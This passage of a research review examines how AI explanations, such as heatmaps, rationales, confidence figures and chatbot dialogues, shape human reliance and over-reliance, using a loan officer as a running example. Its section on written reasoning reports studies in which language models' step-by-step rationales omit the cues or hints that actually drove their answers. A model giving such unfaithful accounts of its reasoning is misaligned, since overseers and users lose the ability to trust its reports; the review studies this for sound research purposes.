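| **Poorly rated explanation** | Confusing | Revealing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed. Clinicians who saw its poor explanations were more accurate than those who saw only its answer. Poor explanations can therefore be useful if they tend to accompany wrong answers.

But the radiologists rated the explanations' medical content, not their fidelity to the model. An explanation can describe the X-ray accurately and still have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. If an AI wrote a medically sound explanation for every answer, readers would rarely be confused, but they would also get less warning that an answer might be wrong.

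### Can people tell when an explanation is unfaithful?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge an explanation's fidelity by reading it. They would have to know how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. People's ratings of how good an explanation is measure its plausibility, so the paper advises researchers not to use them as evidence of fidelity.

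The argument is sound for a single explanation, but people who see many might notice that the explanations don't help them predict what the model does. Baer and colleagues created a task in which this was nearly the only clue to whether the explanations were true to the model. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each overlaid with a heatmap, and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put the line in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Other random bumps of about the same size disguised that peak or valley, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look, and neither common sense nor expertise could help.

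The researchers lowered the heatmap's fidelity by sliding the highlighted area sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. People made 20 practice predictions and saw the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
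|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but barely worse at 55% than at 70%. Reducing overlap from 100% to 85% could have changed accuracy by anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Heatmaps may therefore stop being useful after a moderate loss of fidelity, somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, but we don't know where methods in real use fall on this scale.

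People only partly noticed the loss. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 45% predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. At 70% overlap, 40% still said they understood, although nobody predicted more than 15 correctly. Participants had just seen the AI's true answers to 20 practice cases, so they had a better chance of noticing the problem than most users of real systems. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

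People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. With fully faithful heatmaps, ratings and prediction accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated (r = .28 to .43). With less faithful heatmaps, most of the correlations were close to zero.

Even when the heatmaps were completely faithful to the model, more than half of the people who saw them predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. Some described only the coloured areas and apparently never looked at the line beneath them.

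The experiment by Baer and colleagues has important gaps. It had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the unfaithful heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment leaves out the two of the four cases in which the AI is wrong. Predicting an AI's answers is also a proxy task, the kind of test that gave misleading results in the food study by Buçinca and colleagues.

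*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) comes closer to testing whether explanations that seem plausible also help people perform well. It compared explanations made by people with explanations from integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method that works from the model itself. Participants found the machine's explanations less helpful but performed best with them. Participants who trusted the AI more performed worse. The researchers suspect that the machine's explanations made people more critical, so they were slower to accept wrong answers. If so, these explanations may have helped mainly because they were less convincing, rather than because they were more closely connected to the model.

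### Written reasoning from language models

Unfaithful highlights sometimes look like nonsense, but a language model's rationale rarely does, because the prose is fluent whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers added misleading cues to questions and asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was labelled "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned it. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

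Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Many chatbots show users this reasoning, or a summary of it, and it looks like a record of how the model worked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models. They asked each model the same question with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in the file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

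Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both clearly improved on the 2023 result but still usually left the hint out. They mentioned it less often on harder questions, where readers most need help. Reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so a long, detailed rationale doesn't show that the model has disclosed everything.

A short calculation shows how little a reader can conclude from a rationale's silence. Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a postcode influenced the model's decision. Suppose also that the rationale mentions such an influence 25% of the time when there is one, and never when there is none. If it doesn't mention the postcode, the chance that the postcode mattered anyway is:

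(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

The officer's suspicion should barely change. If rationales always disclosed the postcode's influence, the officer could rule it out whenever a rationale didn't mention it. The 25% disclosure rate comes from planted hints in exam-style questions, so the rate for postcodes could be quite different, and newer models may disclose more or less than these two did.

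Researchers are also still working out how far to trust the measurements. Hint experiments change the text that a model reads, whereas other tests change the model's weights, for example by removing the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, and the two kinds of test can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis completed in July 2026, includes a framework for checking the reliability of existing measures of faithful reasoning, and describes designing reliable ones as a continuing challenge. If a vendor claimed that its chatbot's reasoning was 80% faithful, the figure would therefore mean little unless the vendor also named the test.

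How much it matters whether an explanation is true to the model depends on what the reader needs it for. If readers can check the argument itself, as with the LSAT questions, a valid argument supports its conclusion even if the model reached the answer another way. But if the loan officer wants to know whether missed payments or the postcode led the model to reject an application, she can't find out just by reading the explanation carefully.

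## Does the form of the explanation change what people do?

A bank can present an AI's explanation to a loan officer as coloured cells, a bar chart, a paragraph or a chatbot she can question. The form affects how long people spend on the explanation and how often they follow the AI, but in most experiments it has done little to help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Cognitive fit

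According to cognitive fit theory, people do better at a task when information comes in the form the task needs. Vessey set out the theory in 1991, and much of the early work compared tables with graphs (*Adaptive cognitive fit*, 2022). If the loan officer wants to know exactly what an applicant owed in March, a table gives her the figure. If she wants to know whether the debt is growing, a graph shows the trend at a glance, whereas with a table she has to compare twelve monthly figures in her head. A good fit reduces mental transformation and misreadings, according to *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization* (2025). This is consistent with the maze experiments, in which highlighted routes reduced over-reliance but written directions did not.

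The theory also implies that no form is best for everything. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 decision-makers from industry either a dashboard or a chatbot for looking up factory data. Each person did three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate. The experiment compared ways of looking up data rather than explanations of an AI's answer, but it shows that a form can save effort without improving decisions.

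Cognitive fit concerns how easily people take information in, not whether the information is right. In the mazes, a wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so a clearer picture made the mistake easier to see. Most explanations of a wrong answer contain no such obvious sign of error, and a form that is easier to absorb may make the wrong answer more convincing.

### Highlights, bar charts and text

Spillner and colleagues compared three forms of feature attribution in their student drop-out task. Participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's answer and then decided again. Of the 283 participants, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlights in the table of student data, 63 saw a bar chart and 74 saw a text. The table below compares each form of explanation with the no-explanation group. The figures for switching cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first prediction.

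| Form | Time spent after the AI's answer | Odds of switching to the AI's answer | 95% interval for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times | 1.2 to 20.7 |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times | 2.0 to 21.7 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone who would switch in 36% of cases without an explanation would switch in 79% of cases if the odds were 6.5 times as high. The intervals are so wide that the true effects of charts and text could be anywhere from modest to very large. The switching figures are for people without experience of AI. For those with experience, the text raised the odds only about 1.8 times.

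Across all the groups, people switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but text explanations seem to have removed most of this ability for people without AI experience, who switched to right answers 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience did better with text, switching to right answers 51.1% of the time and to wrong ones 36.9% of the time. With bar charts, however, they switched to wrong answers more often (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

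Text and charts do not necessarily persuade people by making them think for longer. A paragraph takes longer to read than a few coloured cells, and accuracy was no higher when people took more time. Cognitive fit would arguably favour the highlights, because they sat in a table people had already studied. The highlights took the least time but had no clear effect on switching.

Some of the difference between highlights and the other forms could also come from the numbers behind the explanations. The groups with highlights and with no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and then worked out how well each input fitted them. The chart and text groups took part later, with a real model and a standard attribution method. The analysis was exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues had originally planned to answer other questions.

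### Asking the AI questions

A fixed explanation may not address what a loan officer wants to know. In a dialogue, she could ask why the model rejected an applicant, and then what would happen if he borrowed less. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of this kind of dialogue with 306 people, who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them.

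One group saw only the AI's answer. The others could explore five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and the effect of changing an applicant's details. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard with tabs, a scripted dialogue with buttons, a scripted dialogue that also referred to the reasons people had given for their first decision, or a free conversation with a language model. The table shows each group's average on the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

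| Interface | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted dialogue | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted dialogue using the person's reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| Language model | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

When people first decided correctly but the AI's answer was wrong, those who saw only the answer kept their decision more than half the time. Every interface with explanations significantly lowered that share. It fell to 11% with the language model, which was also significantly lower than with the dashboard. Only the scripted dialogue significantly increased how often people accepted correct advice after a wrong first decision. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059), and every group was less accurate than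 the AI alone.

The tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the dialogue gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did. People who used the dashboard or a scripted dialogue rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw no explanation, but the ratings did not differ significantly between dashboard and dialogue. On an objective measure of understanding, people who talked to the language model did worse than people with the other explanation interfaces. When they named the three inputs that mattered most to their own decision, their choices matched the AI's ranking less well.

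He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, which the language model's fluent answers may have strengthened. This is plausible, but they added the language-model group after registering their study plan. People also had to view at least two types of explanation in each conversation, and the conversations took much longer than using the dashboard, so the groups may have differed in the amount of explanation they saw as well as its form.

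### Reasons, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give supporting details with an answer, and many add links to sources. The details give reasons to believe the answer, while a source may let the reader check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined the two separately in a preregistered experiment with 308 people.

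Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each person saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. An explanation meant details supporting the answer, whether or not they reflected how the chatbot reached it.

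Explanations made people rely more on both right answers (a in the earlier formula) and wrong ones (o). Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People could not have learned of this difference from their own reactions, because explanations and sources both made them more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

It is less clear how the sources helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people in this experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had vetted the sources for quality. They suggest that the names of credible sources may have mattered more than the contents. But if a respectable name only made the answer look better, people should have relied more on wrong answers too. Much of the benefit may have come from the minority who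 clicked, or the links may have prompted others to think more carefully. A real chatbot can also cite irrelevant or invented sources, which might remove or reverse the benefit.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In an earlier part of the project, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT treated contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable. In the experiment, too, people relied less on the chatbot's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways that made people doubt the answer.

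### Evidence beside a written rationale

Warren and colleagues showed the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer, so participants didn't have to follow a link. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, including the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants then decided whether to use its verdict or do more research.

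Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw a written rationale for the verdict, another saw a rationale for how certain the AI was, and a third saw no rationale. Both kinds of rationale quoted or summarised parts of the documents.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
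| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Rationale for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The rationales had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. But they made people significantly less likely to open all the evidence, presumably because a summary seemed to be enough. Even so, only three of the 208 participants opened no evidence, and people reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than any other information on the screen.

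The rationales may not have increased over-reliance here, as they did in the chatbot experiment, because participants had the documents at hand. Participants said they noticed when a rationale misread the evidence. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether having them reduced over-reliance. The option to "do more research" may also have mattered, because it was easy to pick for anyone who doubted an answer. In most other experiments, participants had to commit to an answer.

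Explanations may also help more when they cite evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs. Teams switched appropriately 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or closely resembled the question's wording. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right, but it wasn't among the features that best predicted the teams' choices. The explanations weren't randomly assigned, so the ones that cited clues may have come from better systems or easier questions.

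### Advice split by type of input

Another option is to show what each part of the input suggests on its own. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Half saw only the combined verdict, while the others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Some people in each half also saw written explanations.

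Explanations raised accuracy from roughly 62% to 65%, which is about a 16% increase in the odds of a correct decision (95% interval: no effect to a 33% increase). The AI alone was right on 75% of the cars. The gain came from people following correct advice more often (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without), because they got no better at overriding wrong advice.

Splitting the verdict had a similar but less useful effect. People followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often, but they also overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant. Overall accuracy still rose by about 2.2 points because the AI was usually right, but this increase was not significant.

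When the photographs and specifications agreed, people followed the split verdict more readily, even though agreement was no evidence that the verdict was correct. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. When the two disagreed, decisions did not change, although the researchers had expected the disagreement to act as a warning.

Agreement between the AIs similarly influenced teams in the trivia matches. Teams switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, compared with 45% when only one did. This was usually sensible, because two AIs that agree are often right. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

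### Stated confidence as a rival

A confidence figure takes up screen space and reader attention that could go to an explanation. The loan officer can use the figure to decide which answers to doubt, but not to find out what might be wrong with them.

A confidence figure is useful only to the extent that it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the bank's model reports high confidence on 80 of 100 applications and low confidence on the other 20, and is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the officer always follows the model, she gets 72 + 10 = 82 decisions right. If she follows it only when its confidence is high, and decides the other 20 herself with 70% accuracy, she gets 72 + 14 = 86 right. But if the model is right on 82% of both groups, the same strategy gives her 65.6 + 14 = 79.6, which is worse than always following the model.

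In a study of meal choices for people with type 2 diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared confidence figures with five other kinds of support. The 108 participants chose the better of two meals in 20 pairs, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of these additions:

- a short written explanation;
- pictures with the foods marked and labelled;
- confidence figures for the AI and the participant;
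- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's;
- questions from the AI about the meals;
- a chart of past performance by the AI and the participant.

The clearest result is that accuracy rose significantly among people shown the confidence figures (p = 0.004), who also became better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting its answer when it was wrong. The paper is inconsistent about text and pictures. One passage reports a significant gain with pictures and none with text, while the abstract and discussion report a gain with text and none with pictures. The paper also attributes a significant fall in trust to the AI's questions in one place and to the performance chart in another. Even if the paper were consistent, the lack of a significant effect would be weak evidence of no effect, because there were only 18 people for each kind of support.

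Even the result for confidence needs caution. Each participant's figure was a language model's estimate of how likely they were to choose correctly. The model's instructions included the correct answer to the current question, which a real system would not have, so the figure may have given people a clue.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked at confidence and explanations together. They reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. All of them saw the AI's confidence, along with either feature attributions for the individual case or an explanation built on rules or the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, their statistical model implies the following rates of correct decisions:

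| | AI's confidence low | AI's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or general behaviour | 49% | 73% |
| Feature attribution | 59% | 81% |

High AI confidence had a much larger effect than the type of explanation, and neither effect seems to have changed the size of the other. However, an AI tends to be confident about easy cases, which people are also more likely to get right by themselves. Everyone saw a confidence figure, so Cau and Spano can't separate its effect from the difficulty of the case. They have much less data on wrong answers, with 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. In those, feature attributions reduced over-reliance among people who say they dislike effortful thinking and increased it among people who enjoy it.

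People also respond to an AI's stated confidence when it is unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often with high and low certainty. People still used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The trivia teams had a related problem. Their AIs came from different developers, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost useless for working out who was right. Gor and colleagues found that teams seldom gave confidence as their reason for a decision, and only 52.3% of the decisions they based on it were correct.

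Showing people an explanation along with the AI's confidence figure has not reliably helped them more than showing the figure alone. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations on any of their three tasks. In the student experiments on visual puzzles and LSAT questions, the AI's probabilities appeared to help more than a written explanation on the puzzles, while the explanation helped more on the LSAT questions. One possible reason is that people benefit from an explanation when they can check its reasoning, and otherwise need to know how much to trust the answer.

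### Which differences have been repeated

In several experiments, people followed an AI more often when it gave written reasons, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found this with factual questions, and it also appeared in the experiments with medical students and with persuasive explanations from language models. The fact-checking experiment is an exception, possibly because people had the evidence in front of them. Changing the form of an explanation also repeatedly altered reliance more than accuracy, as with dashboards and dialogues for loans and split verdicts for used cars. Haag's pooled results showed no significant difference in accuracy between types of explanation. In more than one experiment, people followed a confident AI more readily than an unsure one, but the benefit depended on how reliable the confidence figure was.

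The evidence for other differences comes from single experiments. Only Spillner and colleagues compared highlights, a bar chart and text in this way, and their groups also differed in how the attributions were calculated. The evidence that a language-model dialogue leads to especially strong over-reliance comes from one group of 61 people, and the evidence that contradictions have a protective effect comes from three explanations. The evidence that sources reduce over-reliance is stronger, because Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random in a large, preregistered experiment. But this is still only one experiment, and the researchers had checked the sources it used.

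## Can more explanation make people understand less?

Any explanation takes attention that a person could otherwise give to the case they are deciding. In experiments, extra detail has sometimes helped people learn how a system works, but it has also left them worse at noticing when the system is badly wrong.

### Limited working memory

Working memory holds information while people use it. In 1956 the psychologist Miller argued that it has room for about seven items. An item can combine several pieces of information if people already know them as a unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

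Suppose a loan application lists a monthly income of €40,000 because someone entered the annual figure by mistake. If the screen shows only "approve", the loan officer has little to read except the form and may well spot the error. If it also shows eight factors with their weights, she has to work out what the weights mean and how they add up, which leaves her less attention for checking whether the income is plausible.

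A long explanation could also have the opposite effect. Lage and colleagues mention that it might push people to think more slowly and carefully. Which effect is stronger depends on what people do with the extra detail.

### Visible models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 people, that varied how much of a model people could see. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York flats. Most had help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results.

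The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. The four versions of the model predicted the same price for all but one flat. For each of 12 flats, people with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the price.

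People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have helped.

On ordinary flats, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors of the four groups in guessing the model's predictions. Their own prices were also the furthest from those predictions and the least accurate. They had all the information needed to calculate each prediction, yet their guesses were worse than those of people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment produced the same pattern.

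The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = .003). For the other flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, although people who saw them gave less accurate prices.

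A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced all 12 flats before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that pricing the flats unaided had made people notice the odd layouts.

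The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing some of its 800 participants a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated prices (p < .001 for both unusual flats). With the message, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

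The researchers attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. The results fit that account, but the visible model in the fourth experiment had only two weights to take in. Perhaps the weights also made the price look justified, since anyone could see that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to over a million dollars. The message would have helped in either case, but it relied on the researchers knowing which flats were odd, and a bank would need a second system to detect unusual applications. The experiments also covered only one task and one kind of model, and the participants were online workers who earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy.

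### Which details take the most time

Lage and colleagues measured how much different kinds of detail slow people down. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in circumstances would affect it.

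| Addition to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. A bank might define a "strained" applicant as one who has missed a payment and owes more than half a year's income, and use that word in several rules. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately than when they repeated its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan.

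Concepts clearly slowed people in both the food and medicine versions. The effect of length is less certain because it was significant in only one version, and the paper's text and table differ on which one.

None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. But the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a practice test. A loan officer with a queue of files may not take the extra time, and the added detail could then make her less accurate. It also makes checking take more effort, so she has less reason to check at all.

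### Estimating the load of a chart

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for designers to measure how demanding an explanation is before anyone reads it. The method applies to charts that show how a predicted house price changes with factors such as the student-teacher ratio of local schools. It splits each curve wherever the curve changes direction, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three sections. A factor with a steady effect can appear as a straight line or as a single bar.

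To find out how much each piece adds, they timed 305 people studying one of 27 sets of charts for a memory test. In their formula for the logarithm of reading time, a bar counts for about two-thirds as much as a straight-line graph, and each section of a curve counts for a little over half as much. The formula also included people's age and how well they remembered the charts. It accounted for about a third of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

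Their software then simplifies the charts. It smooths curves with many bends, turns nearly straight ones into bars and drops factors that matter little. It also records how much accuracy each version loses. For the house-price data, it found a mixture of curves and bars that was about as accurate as the full set of curves, with a load close to that of a simple bar chart. Nearly 400 people then tested the three versions.

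| Charts | Reading time | Recall from memory | "What if" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars only | Shorter | Better | Least accurate |
| Mixture | Shorter | Better | In between |
| Full curves | Longest | Worst | Most accurate |

The "what if" questions asked how much the price would change if one factor changed, and people could look at the charts while they answered. This is closer to a loan officer's work than drawing a chart from memory is, and the most demanding version of the chart worked best for it. So simplifying a chart saved effort but removed information that people could use. However, the participants were unusually good with charts, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried the study passed a chart-reading test.

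### How much to say about a disappointing grade

More information can also lower trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reported an experiment in which 103 learners on an online course graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

One group of learners saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short description of how the algorithm had adjusted it, and a third saw that description plus the original grades and the adjustments. Four questions then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

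| Information shown | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners who saw only the description trusted the system as much as the others did. When learners also saw the original grades, the disappointed ones again trusted it less than the others. The amount of information made no significant difference to trust overall (p = .42), but its effect depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = .035).

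Kizilcec sees this as early evidence that trust is highest when people get a moderate amount of information. The evidence is thin, since each group had only 30 to 39 learners and the paper reports no direct test of the fall from 3.72 to 2.77. The third version also differed in content, not just length. Learners who saw their original grades may have objected to the grades themselves, which Kizilcec raises as a possible explanation along with confusion. If they had good reason to object, their lower trust doesn't mean the explanation failed. The closest parallel in the loan example is a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair.

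### Longer answers from language models

A language model can easily lengthen an explanation, and readers may take the length as a sign of quality. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 179 people read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". All three lengths came with high, medium and low stated confidence.

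People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers that gave no reasons. The evidence for both differences was strong. For long versus short explanations, the Bayes factor was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't.

Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference. In a related experiment, the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained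 useful information about the models' errors that readers could not get from the prose.

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model. A specialist might have found a flaw in a long explanation that wouldn't have been visible in a short one. The AUC comparison was also between long explanations and none, so it shows that around 100 words of reasons didn't help these readers, but not whether 30 words would have been better. And people rated their confidence in each answer, which differs from deciding whether to act on it.

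Two experiments tested the effect of adding explanations, but neither compared long explanations with short ones. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a larger study, tested people who seek health information from language models. Adding a "mechanistic explanation" had no significant effect on their trust (p = .071) or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on the model (p = .773).

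### When fuller explanations helped

The best-known evidence in favour of detail comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a small study of a music recommender. The study distinguished completeness, which is how much of the system an explanation covers, from soundness, which is how truthfully it describes the parts it covers and is close to fidelity. Seventeen people each received one of four sets of paper explanations and listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

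Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model of the recommender, or their idea of how it worked, by counting correct and incorrect statements. Three of the four highest scores came from people who got the most complete and truthful explanations, while most people who got a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best.

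People who saw the recommender's real, complicated reasons for each song, but little about the rest of the system, had some of the poorest mental models of how it worked. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw oversimplified explanations, which reduced each choice to a single feature, such as loudness.

With four or five people per version, these patterns are only suggestive. The interviewer's questions also gave people a reason to study the explanations, in sessions of up to two hours. Most importantly, Kulesza and colleagues measured whether people could describe the system, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured whether people corrected a specific wrong answer. Both results can be true, because in the latter study the people who saw the two-feature model's weights understood the model best but still corrected its error on the three-bathroom flat less than people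 who saw no weights.

Other studies measured acceptance. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone and colleagues on clinical advice, in which very detailed explanations raised trust but also caused over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but lowered trust, so a designer who looked only at trust would have chosen the detailed version.

Fuller explanations don't always raise acceptance, either. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. An AI suggested a quantity in 30 of the rounds, and only 8.5% of the 609 participants earned more than it did.

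| Explanation of the AI | Rounds in which people followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both | 35.7% |

People who read both explanations followed the AI less often than people who read neither (p = .015), even though following it would usually have earned them more. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. Detailed explanations can therefore make people rely on AI too little as well as too much.

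### A short reason first, with detail on request

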